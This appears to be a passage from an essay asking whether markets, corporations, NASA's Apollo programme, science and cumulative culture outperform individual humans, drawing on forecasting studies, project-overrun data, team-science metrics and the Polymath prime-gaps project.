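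Maloney and Mulherin could not establish whose knowledge had moved the price, and they found no sign that Thiokol's own executives had sold shares. One event is weak evidence of a general ability. A blind guess among the four candidates would be right a quarter of the time, and people retell this case because the price turned out to be right. The market also did not outperform the best-informed individuals. Thiokol's engineers had advised against the launch the night before because they feared the seals would fail in cold weather. However, the price did give anyone who saw it in a newspaper a good reason to suspect Thiokol months before the official report.

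### Prediction markets and top forecasters

Orange juice traders reveal information about the weather only as a side effect of their trading. In a prediction market, people bet directly on whether an event will happen, usually by trading contracts that pay $1 if it does.

The Good Judgment Project was a research team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. It compared prediction markets with other ways of getting forecasts from a crowd. Volunteers forecast political and economic events, and the researchers scored them by the Brier method, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result, counted as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Always saying 50% scores 0.5, and a perfect forecast scores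 0.

Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and Dan Gardner summarise the results in *Superforecasting* (2015). Teams of ordinary volunteers beat the unweighted crowd by about 10%, and prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%. Teams of "superforecasters", the top 2% or so from the previous year, beat the markets by 15% to 30%.

One of the superforecasters, a retired computer programmer named Doug Lorch, also did better than a market. He finished fifth out of 2,800 volunteers in year one and first in year two, with a Brier score of 0.14 in year two. Tetlock and Gardner say he beat a prediction market on the same questions by 40%, which implies the market scored about 0.23. Some of his lead was probably luck, as is usual for the winner among 2,800 people. He could also read his teammates' arguments in year two. Even so, finishing near the top twice is good evidence that one person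 can be more accurate than a small market.

These markets were small and used play money, so a liquid market with real stakes might have done better. The quality of the participants may matter more than the method, though. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or to polls that asked for probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters, and made the combined forecast more extreme. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), Atanasov and colleagues found that markets and team polls were about equally accurate when both used the same kind of people. Small groups of elite forecasters beat larger groups of less skilled ones under either method.

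Real-money markets have since become far larger, but their prices are still sometimes wrong. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 American presidential campaign, when people traded over $2 billion. By their measure, 93% of the markets on PredictIt, which limited how much each person could bet, did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, both much bigger exchanges. These percentages do not rank the exchanges fairly, because each listed different questions. But Clinton and Huang also found identical contracts trading at different prices, so at least one price for each was not the best estimate of the event's probability.

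Price gaps between prediction markets can last because closing them costs money. At one point in 2016, prices on PredictIt implied a 60% chance that Hillary Clinton would become president, while prices on the British exchange Betfair implied 80%. Buying Clinton on PredictIt for 60 cents and Donald Trump on Betfair for 20 cents would have cost 80 cents and paid a dollar if either won. Fees, taxes and betting limits removed most of the profit.

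Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan (2025) found a more regular error in over 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the deadline approached, but unlikely events were overpriced. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. Anyone who knows this can predict the direction of the error, so these prices are not efficient. But exploiting the error requires a large stake for a small average gain. If a 5-cent contract wins only 2% of the time, someone who bets against it puts up 95 cents to earn an average of 3 cents, before fees.

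Prices on Kalshi have done better on economic statistics. Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright (2026) found in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* that these prices broadly matched established forecasts of American interest rates and inflation, and beat professional forecasters on the headline inflation rate. Kalshi opened in 2021, so the comparison covers few years. It also uses surveys, which combine many people's forecasts, rather than the forecasts of the best individual economist.

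### Bubbles

Prices sometimes rise to absurd levels and collapse, which is hard to explain if they are such good estimates. The Nasdaq index of mainly technology shares fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Yudkowsky replies that a price can be badly wrong without anyone being able to say when it will change. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, publicly asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The S&P 500 then more than doubled, and even at its lowest point in 2002 it was slightly higher than on the day he spoke. Anyone who bet against shares after his speech would have lost a great deal of money, and might never have been proved right.

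People who seem to have found a reliable error in market prices may have missed a risk. Arbital gives the example of traders who earn a steady income by selling options. Some options work like insurance against a crash, so the seller can collect small payments for years and then lose everything in a week.

The reply works well for predictions about the next month but less well for longer periods. The economist Robert Shiller showed that when shares are expensive relative to their companies' average earnings over the past ten years, returns over the next decade tend to be low. That is a foreseeable error if investors are too optimistic, though there are few separate decades in which to test the pattern.

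Markets also make obvious errors. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm on the stock market and planned to give its own shareholders the rest, about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. After the first day of trading, a Palm share cost $95 and a 3Com share $82. Each 3Com share therefore came with over $140 of Palm stock, which implied that 3Com's other businesses were worth about minus $60 a share. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler explain in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003) that the error lasted because traders could correct it only by borrowing Palm shares and selling them, and few were available to borrow. Prices are most reliable where people can easily bet on either a rise or a fall.

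### Estimates without plans

Even if a market price were perfectly accurate, someone would still have to do most of the work of choosing an action. This is why, in Yudkowsky's example, trading alone does not produce a good design for a nuclear plant. In Hayek's example, manufacturers learn from the price of tin only that they should use less of it, and they have to find the substitutes themselves.

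Markets can help people choose between plans that already exist. An organiser could open one market on the cost of the plant under design A and another on its cost under design B, then refund trades on the design that the builder rejects. But an engineer still has to draw both designs, and the prices may mislead. If traders expect the builder to choose A only after raising plenty of money, A may look better simply because well-funded projects go better.

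Traders in a market can also pass up a gain that a single planner would take. Suppose Alice and Bob face two offers. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and the second would take two mushrooms from Bob and give Alice three peppers. Together, the offers would leave Alice two peppers better off and Bob no worse off. But if the offers are considered separately, Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second. They can agree to accept both and share the extra peppers, but they have to think of that arrangement and trust each other to keep to it.

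## Firms, governments and large projects

Companies and government agencies are better candidates than markets for something that outperforms every human at choosing actions. A market price is only an estimate, but the members of an organisation also think of plans, choose between them and carry them out.

### The claim that organisations are already superintelligent

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued that corporations are intelligent agents. He used a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A corporation has goals and plans, and it keeps its knowledge in its files and its employees' heads. It is also distinct from any one member, since Apple was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

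Kuipers did not call corporations superintelligent. He thought that they have no imagination of their own and that individuals are far better at imagining things that do not exist yet, as Jobs did with Apple's products.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many organisations already exceed human intelligence and improve themselves by buying computers and hiring analysts. It quotes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI safety. He said some organisations beat the typical person at jobs such as digging oil wells, but none is as good as humans at everything, including music and novels. The post replies that only skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count. That rule is too generous, because the chess program Stockfish would also qualify, since it has every skill its goal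 requires.

The economist Glen Weyl made the broadest claim, in a talk at Harvard in November 2025. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which all have capabilities that individuals lack. One of his examples was Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management in which managers gave line workers carefully chosen information about the rest of the production process, and the workers found ways to improve their own steps. He also stressed common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't realise that everyone else sees it too until a child laughs.

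Groups do have these advantages, but Weyl sets a low standard. Almost any group can do things that its members can't do alone. Two people, for example, can carry a sofa that neither could lift. Weyl also cares more about whether a system monitors itself and responds by its own logic than about how well it does a task. A corporation could meet his standard and still do most tasks worse than a good employee.

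Genewein and colleagues also write that human intelligence adds up to "superintelligent social and organizational entities", which they attribute to parallel work and specialisation. But they require an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, and a large company is at best such a group, so it would not meet their requirement.

### Aircraft design and strategy

Yudkowsky gives a more mixed assessment in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He thinks Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because many people can divide the work. But he doubts that a company as big as Microsoft could have beaten the world Go champion in 2010, because it would not have played far above the level of its strongest player. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists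 than their smartest employee. They also have no basic speed advantage over their members.

The Go match is a thought experiment, and Yudkowsky offers no measurements of corporate strategy. His real example, Kasparov's win over the World, is weaker evidence now that a crowd has drawn a game against Carlsen.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues that adding people to a company might not improve its strategy much, because someone has to recognise a good idea before the company can adopt it. In one of its games against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that commentators took for a mistake but that helped it win. If an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested that move, the others would probably have rejected it. Anyone can recognise a bad rocket when it explodes, but testing rockets this way is expensive.

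Miles also distinguishes being superhuman at one task from being superhuman in general. SpaceX designs better rockets than any individual engineer could, which makes it superintelligent at rocket design, but only in the sense that a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic. SpaceX covers more subjects than any one engineer, but in each subject it is no more skilled than its best specialist.

One commenter on AISafety.info's article about corporations thought that clever enough organisation could overcome these limits, because many ordinary minds might together emulate a greater one. Nobody has shown how to do this. Such a group also seems unlikely to think quickly, since every message between two people takes longer than a signal inside one brain.

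### How NASA divided up Apollo

NASA's Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon in 1969, was too large for any one person to design or carry out. The agency's centre in Huntsville, Alabama, was responsible for the Saturn rockets, its centre in Houston for the spacecraft, and a third centre in Florida for launches. Contractors took on smaller parts of the work, including North American, which built the command and service module that carried the crew to lunar orbit and back, and Grumman, which built the lunar module that landed. American Spacecraft's *Apollo Integration* explains that a fitting designed in Huntsville and made in California had to connect exactly with one designed in Texas and made in New York. The support equipment at the launch site alone included more than 34,000 items.

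Engineers call such a connection an interface, and Apollo's engineers tried to keep interfaces simple. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme, describes the most important one. Only about 100 wires joined the rocket to the spacecraft. For example, a signal from the rocket could fire the spacecraft's escape motor, but the spacecraft's own batteries supplied the power. One person could therefore understand the whole interface and work out the effects of a change on either side.

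Low guessed that ten times as many wires would have required a hundred or perhaps a thousand times as many people. A hundred is about right if any two wires can affect each other, since 100 wires form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 wires form 499,500. This simplicity made the rocket heavier, because each stage carried its own radio transmitters.

People from different centres still had to agree on the details, so in October 1961 Wernher von Braun, who ran the Huntsville centre, and Robert Gilruth, his counterpart in Houston, created a board with four panels. A panel's agreement committed each centre to a course of action. By 1963 there were seven panels and ten other coordinating groups, and Gilruth complained of "too many meetings". The three centre directors settled disputes between them, but von Braun thought they sometimes passed up the best solution for a compromise. NASA's headquarters then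 set up its own review board.

Headquarters had first wanted General Electric to make sure all the parts would work together. The centres saw this as a threat to their authority, and other contractors did not want a competitor supervising them. The dispute lasted until August 1963, a year and a half after NASA signed the contract. General Electric kept its work on testing and reliability but became a consultant on integration rather than its manager. According to American Spacecraft, all three centres were also reluctant to share information that might weaken their authority.

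A few people still made the decisions that affected several parts at once. In 90 meetings from June 1967 to July 1969, a board considered 1,697 changes to the spacecraft, about 19 per meeting, and approved 1,341. The changes ranged from a new hatch to a piece of plastic inside an astronaut's pen. Senior engineers, flight staff and contractors' managers contributed, but the programme manager, Low, made the final decisions. He wrote that he would make few, if any, of them differently, although he was judging his own work.

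NASA's leaders also changed the order of the flights. In August 1968 the lunar module was late, but the command and service module was doing well in tests, so they provisionally decided to send Apollo 8 into lunar orbit without a lunar module. It flew that December. Thousands of people supplied the test results, but a small group could weigh them and make the decision.

Much of Apollo's reliability came from checking, which is easy to divide among many people. Technicians shook and heated components that were otherwise ready for installation. About 5% failed the vibration tests and 10% the thermal tests. Low thought that if these components had failed in flight, NASA would probably still have been waiting for its first landing.

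The staff also worked quickly when they could divide a problem among themselves. Between flights, they had about six weeks to explain everything that had gone wrong on the previous flight. Apollo 10 had 38 anomalies, including a fuel-cell temperature that rose and fell unexpectedly. Low estimated that a research project on a problem like the fuel-cell one might have taken a year or more.

### Forecasts inside companies

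Yudkowsky thinks companies are clearly not efficient in his sense, because people can often see a better strategy than the one a company is pursuing. Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, so records of forecasts are a fairer test.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials company. Employees traded on questions such as how many cars Ford would sell next week or whether Google would finish a project on time. Ford already had expert sales forecasters. At the other two firms, Cowgill and Zitzewitz used a knowledgeable employee's estimates as the expert forecasts. These were either ranges that were supposed to be equally likely or a figure that the result was equally likely to fall above or below.

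The table gives the results from an earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013).

| Firm | What people forecast | Expert forecast | Market's mean squared error, compared with the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | weekly sales of six models | official sales forecast | 26% lower |
| Google | demand for products | ranges from a product manager | 27% lower |
| Third firm | economic statistics | equally likely ranges | 8% lower |
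| Third firm | economic statistics | a single middle figure | 9% lower |

The difference at Ford might be due to chance, since a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if both forecasts were equally accurate. The other differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the experts at Google and the third firm may have put less effort into their ranges than Ford's forecasters put into an official prediction.

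Employees therefore knew things that the expert forecasts left out. Each market combined many people's trades, so this does not show that any one employee could have beaten the experts. At Ford, the most accurate combination of the expert and market forecasts gave weight to both, so the experts also knew something that the market forecast left out.

Employees trading in Google's markets were predictably too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that when the market put the chance at 50%, the project met its deadline only about a quarter of the time. Members of a project and their friends tended to bet on its success, while programmers and staff at the main offices tended to bet against it and earned more. The bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data.

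*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on Google alone, found that new employees were more optimistic than others and that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades. A large company can therefore have fewer independent opinions than employees.

Knowing about a problem is useful only if managers act on it. A senior Google executive admitted at a company meeting that he and his colleagues had failed for six straight quarters to fill an important post. Employees had bet heavily against success each time. The managers then changed their plans and filled the post that quarter. At four other companies, however, senior managers had internal prediction markets closed or restricted after prices suggested a project was in trouble. One of those projects became a well-known disaster, according to Cowgill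 and Zitzewitz, who could not name it.

### Large projects that miss their targets

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them, including dams, railways, computer systems and Olympic Games. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that the projects come from 136 countries and date back to 1910. Flyvbjerg published the results in a 2023 book with Dan Gardner.

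| Target | Share of projects that met it |
|---|---|
| Budget | just under half |
| Budget and schedule | 8.5% |
| Budget, schedule and promised benefits | 0.5% |

Gardner gives the first figure in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), and the other two appear in The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023). Together, the figures imply that fewer than one in five of the projects that stayed on budget also finished on time, and that only one in seventeen of those that did both delivered the promised benefits.

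Few projects would meet every target even with good forecasts. If each estimate were as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors were independent, a quarter of projects would meet both budget and schedule, and an eighth would meet all three targets. The real shares are about a third and a twenty-fifth of those figures, respectively, so most estimates must have been too optimistic.

Flyvbjerg found the same pattern in older data on very large projects. Nine in ten went over budget, and *Why Mass Media Matter to Planning Research* (2013) reports that the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. On average, twelve urban rail projects cost 40% more and carried 48% fewer passengers than planned, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). A line with both average errors would cost about 2.7 times as much per passenger as planned. The Channel Tunnel's owner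 told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction went 80% over budget.

An outsider who knew only these averages could have predicted the direction of the next error, so the planners' estimates were not efficient. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) describes a remedy called reference class forecasting, in which planners start from the results of similar projects. If earlier rail lines cost 40% more than planned, a planner would raise a $1 billion estimate to $1.4 billion. This adjustment takes no engineering expertise, but it does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Flyvbjerg's own team helped assess the risks of HS2, a British high-speed railway whose estimated cost later doubled.

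Overruns measure the accuracy of forecasts more than the quality of the finished product. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, but it works extremely well, and no individual could have built it with any budget.

### Low ability or conflicting goals

People who want a project to go ahead may understate its cost deliberately. Flyvbjerg calls one result "survival of the unfittest" in *What you Should Know about Megaprojects and Why* (2014). Governments choose the projects that look best on paper, and those tend to have the most exaggerated forecasts. A promoter who wins approval this way has achieved his own goal, so the overrun reflects the government's mistake in believing him and is not evidence that he is a poor forecaster.

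Choosing between projects by their estimated cost can cause overruns even if every planner is honest and unbiased. Suppose ten proposals would each really cost $100 million, and their estimates follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of $20 million. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about $69 million, so a government that picks that proposal will typically pay about 45% more than it expected. It could avoid the surprise by adjusting the winning estimate upwards.

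Flyvbjerg's finding that overruns stayed constant for 70 years counts against the idea that they are innocent mistakes, because people usually learn from errors they want to avoid. But sincere optimism can also persist when each project has a new team. Google's markets suggest that deliberate and sincere optimism both matter. Employees who bet on their own projects may have been trying to impress their managers, but a change of mood better explains why optimism rose after days when Google's share price went up.

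Conflicting goals also make it harder to say what an organisation is trying to achieve. In Yudkowsky's example, an executive passes up a profit because he fears personal legal trouble. The choice is bad for the shareholders but sensible for him. An outsider who calls it a mistake is assuming that the company's goal is profit.

The distinction matters more for an organisation's potential than for its actual performance. In Steiner's terms, a company whose employees hide bad news has a higher potential productivity than actual productivity. While they hide it, the company's decisions are no better than if nobody had known. If better incentives made them speak up, it might perform much better without hiring anyone more able.

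### What case studies cannot settle

Apollo is famous because it succeeded. Historians have less reason to describe how ordinary agencies divided up ordinary projects, and a method that worked for Apollo may also have been common among projects that failed. Flyvbjerg's data partly avoid this problem because they include thousands of projects that disappointed their backers. But Flyvbjerg compares each project with its own plan, not with what an able individual would have planned.

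No one has given one person an organisation's resources, either. General Electric's Apollo contract alone eventually came to more than $615 million. Ten thousand people working for eight years put in 80,000 years of labour, or 2,000 40-year careers. An engineer with that much time would not have to agree with anyone else on how the parts fit together, and might design a better spacecraft than NASA did. She might also overlook a fault that a colleague would have caught.

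## Science, culture and natural selection

NASA finished Apollo in little more than a decade, but some systems build on their earlier results for centuries or longer. Scientists start from what earlier scientists published, children learn techniques that their ancestors improved, and natural selection preserves useful changes in organisms' genes. Each process can produce things that nobody could invent in one lifetime.

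### More than anyone can learn

Among human institutions, science is the strongest candidate for a system that outperforms every individual across many domains. Scientists can predict eclipses, date rocks, read genomes and make vaccines, but one person could master only a small part of this. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) uses a database of about 60 million publications. Someone who read ten of them every day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, or 0.3%. Nobody needs to read most of them, since many are minor or repetitive, but even a physicist who knows her own field thoroughly has to take most of chemistry and medicine on trust.

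Science as a system is hard to compare with individual scientists, because the best scientists use the same literature. Geneticists answer questions about genetics, so in that respect science, like a firm of top specialists, only equals the best human at each task. The accumulated results make a bigger difference. Archimedes was probably as able as any living mathematician, but he could not calculate a satellite's orbit, as a physics student can today.

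Many published results are wrong, and outsiders can foresee some of the errors. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers (2020) gave short descriptions of 27 social-science studies to people with no professional background in the subject. These laypeople correctly guessed whether a study would hold up 59% of the time, or 67% if they also saw how strong the original evidence was. Part of the literature is therefore not efficient, in Yudkowsky's sense, even relative to laypeople. Errors probably get corrected sooner in fields where engineers use the results, because devices based on wrong results fail.

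### Longer training and bigger teams

As scientific results accumulate, new scientists have more to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) called this "the burden of knowledge". He argued that people can respond by studying longer or specialising, and that specialists then need teammates. American patent records fit his argument. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, they switched fields less often, and their teams grew. Jones later estimated that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors began making active contributions at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000.

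Jones, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi had already measured the growth of teams in 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Their 2007 paper, *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, reports that the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Expensive equipment can't be the only cause, because teams' share of papers also rose in the social sciences, from 17.5% in 1955 to 51.5% in 2000, and even in mathematics, from 19% to 57%.

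Team papers in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many by 2000. In the 1950s, the most cited papers in those fields were more likely to come from solo authors, but by the end of the period a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

These figures compare typical teams with typical solo authors, not with the best scientist in the field. Teams may also attract more money and better researchers. A paper with 3.5 authors and 2.1 times as many citations as a solo paper has fewer citations per author.

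### Whether large teams have fewer new ideas

Citation counts do not distinguish a paper that starts a new line of research from one that extends an old one. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tried to separate the two with a disruption index,

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite only the references. If later authors cite the paper alone, D is 1, and the paper has displaced what came before it. If they always cite it together with its sources, D is −1.

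In their data on articles, patents and software, D fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write an article among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same scientists wrote in teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject matter. The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2019 and became one of the best-known findings about scientific teams.

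Huang and Xie replicated the pattern but argue that the index causes it. Large teams cite more references, and the more references a paper has, the more likely a later author is to cite at least one of them, which lowers D. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until papers from every team size had the same distribution of reference counts as solo papers, D rose with team size. They also proposed a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. By that measure, larger teams were more disruptive in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

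Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) soon replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They point to a Nobel Prize-winning paper that reported an exotic state of matter in sodium atoms soon after another team had produced it in rubidium. The paper clearly extended earlier work, and D gives it −0.55, but the new index gives it +0.61. The new score is high because of how it is calculated. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has only 100, at least 900 of the papers citing it must leave out that reference. The score for the pair is then at least (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8, however much the paper owed to the reference. A long reference list usually contains many little-cited papers, which pull the average up.

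Each side has found a real fault in the other's measure. Lin and colleagues deny that D varies consistently with the length of the reference list, but Huang and Xie found a similar bias in randomised citation networks, where no paper is truly disruptive. The best evidence for the original finding is that, among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, teams were still more likely than solo authors to write one of the 5% that most strongly develop earlier work. This covers only one end of the scale, so teams could also be more likely to write the most disruptive papers.

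Huang and Xie also report that Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same fields and decades. A few particle physics discoveries by teams of more than a hundred could explain some of the difference. Still, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that important new science comes mainly from people working alone.

### More researchers for each advance

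Adding researchers does not speed up science in proportion. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. For the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

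Part of the fall in output per researcher depends on measuring progress in percentages. By that measure, doubling the number of transistors on a chip counts as the same progress whether it adds 2,000 or a billion. The economist Thomas Philippon (2022) argued that productivity usually grows by similar amounts each year, not by similar percentages. But even on his view, output per researcher has fallen, because the number of researchers has grown much faster than the yearly gains have.

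Participants in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion disagreed about the cause. One blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot read or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. Another, who had done experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought the easy discoveries were gone. The first graphene experiments, which earned a Nobel Prize, required little more than placing a sheet on a surface and attaching a few wires. Within a few years, a publishable experiment required stacking sheets of graphene and another material without letting them short-circuit, placing wires at exact points, and then destroying the surface underneath. The first explanation also seemed to imply that shrinking science to its size in the 1700s would not change the rate of progress, which he doubted.

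Both explanations are plausible, and neither participant had data to distinguish between them. Either way, science is partly a serial task, since nobody could have done the later graphene experiments before somebody had made graphene.

### Prime gaps

Work on a problem about prime numbers shows unusually clearly what individuals and a crowd each contributed. Some primes are two apart, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians believe there are infinitely many such pairs, but nobody has proved it. Until May 2013, nobody had even proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the field for over a decade, then proved it for a distance of 70 million.

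Zhang worked with patterns of numbers. For example, the pattern (0, 2, 6) stands for n, n + 2 and n + 6, where n is a whole number, and all three may be prime. The pattern (0, 2, 4) cannot give three large primes, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3. Mathematicians call a pattern admissible if no prime creates an obstacle of this kind. Zhang proved that any admissible pattern of 3.5 million numbers contains at least two primes for infinitely many values of n. Those two primes cannot be further apart than the width of the pattern, so mathematicians can lower the bound on the gap between them by proving the same result for smaller patterns or by finding narrower patterns of a given size.

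Others began improving the bound within weeks and soon organised their work as a Polymath project, in which anyone can post ideas on a public blog. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects the participants' accounts. Terence Tao, who led much of the work, describes five groups that worked like a production line. One group might improve an estimate of how evenly primes are spread. A second turned the estimate into a smaller pattern size, and a third found the narrowest pattern of that size. By the end of July 2013 they had reduced the bound to 4,680. Their first draft was 163 pages long, but nobody had to understand all of it during the research.

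The project had only "a dozen or two" active participants, many of them experts, but it also relied on outsiders such as János Pintz, who had been following its progress. When the patterns became small enough for a previously negligible error to matter, he supplied a better method that almost eliminated the error. Science News' *Twin primes and prime bunches in mathematicians' crosshairs* describes the gains as refinements of Zhang's argument that broke no new mathematical ground.

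The next advance came from James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate. He had deliberately avoided problems too close to the project's. He returned to an idea he had abandoned months earlier and saw how to make it work. His method was simpler than Zhang's, did not need the hardest part of Zhang's proof, and gave a bound of 600. Tao independently found much the same method, though not the same bound, and Ben Green (2014) credits both men in *Bounded gaps between primes*. Their separate discoveries suggest that earlier work had brought the method within an expert's reach, although the project's public discussion had not produced it.

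Maynard then joined the crowd. Its members halved the bound to 300 by speeding up his computer code and running it on more powerful machines. They also found a way to use a larger set of functions, and reached 246 in 2014.

| Date | Bound | Size of pattern | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | 3,500,000 | Zhang |
| July 2013 | 4,680 | 632 | Polymath |
| Autumn 2013 | 600 | 105 | Maynard |
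| 2014 | 246 | 50 | Polymath, including Maynard |
| August 2026 | 240 | 49 | Julia Stadlmann |

The size of each reduction is a poor measure of its difficulty. Going from no bound to 70 million was the breakthrough, although the crowd then cut that figure by a factor of about 15,000. Individuals devised the two methods that changed the problem, and the crowd was very good at improving them. This fits expectations for decomposable tasks.

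The crowd also produced mathematics that became useful later. Maynard's method had made the project's estimates unnecessary for this bound, but *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) adapted them and combined them with an older theorem to reach 240. Others have since claimed smaller bounds, including 212 in *A new bound for small gaps between primes*, by Charton, Hong and colleagues, and 186 in OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes*, which credits an AI model with the proof.

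Several other Polymath projects stalled after promising starts, although the first succeeded after six weeks. Maynard thought the prime gaps project went smoothly partly because its goals were clear and its parts were separate. Participants could immediately see whether a suggestion lowered the bound, whereas scientists often disagree for years about whether an idea is an improvement.

### Techniques that nobody fully understands

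Groups also accumulate knowledge without journals or laboratories. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to this cumulative culture. People copy successful neighbours, sometimes make small improvements by luck or insight, and pass on what they have learned. Over many generations, these improvements can combine to solve a problem that none of the people involved understands.

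Henrich's best example is bitter manioc, a root that contains enough cyanide to poison people. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling the root removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it can leave enough cyanide to cause harm after years of eating it. A sensible person who tried boiling alone would feel fine and save hours of work, but she could slowly poison her family. Her family would be safer if she followed the tradition, even without knowing the reason for it.

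Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with a wheel that rolled down a track. Participants moved weights along its spokes to make it go faster, and each person saw the previous person's last two attempts. The wheels became faster over chains of five people, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve. François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) found that people's ability to reason about physical objects did contribute to this kind of improvement, so copying is probably not the whole explanation.

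Henrich also describes explorers who died where local people lived comfortably. In 1845 Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain to search for a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, although Inuit had long lived in the area by hunting seals and building snow houses. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island and learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel.

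Robert Burke and William Wills got into similar trouble in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers then made their own, but probably skipped the steps that remove most of an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They ate plenty of nardoo and still wasted away. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

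These cases show that intelligent people cannot quickly reinvent what a society has learned over centuries. They are not controlled experiments, since Franklin's men were also ill, and the island might not have fed so many newcomers, however skilled. More importantly, an Inuit hunter could do most of the necessary tasks himself. Culture was better than any individual at inventing techniques, but a single person could then learn and use them, whereas no one person can learn and use all the techniques needed to design an airliner.

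Traditions also preserve mistakes. European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years, usually doing more harm than good. *The other superintelligence*, an essay about the scale of modern science, overlooks this kind of failure when it concludes that countries are more intelligent than individuals because they contain many individuals. Millions of people in a country can share a false belief that one careful observer could correct.

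### The Tasmanian dispute

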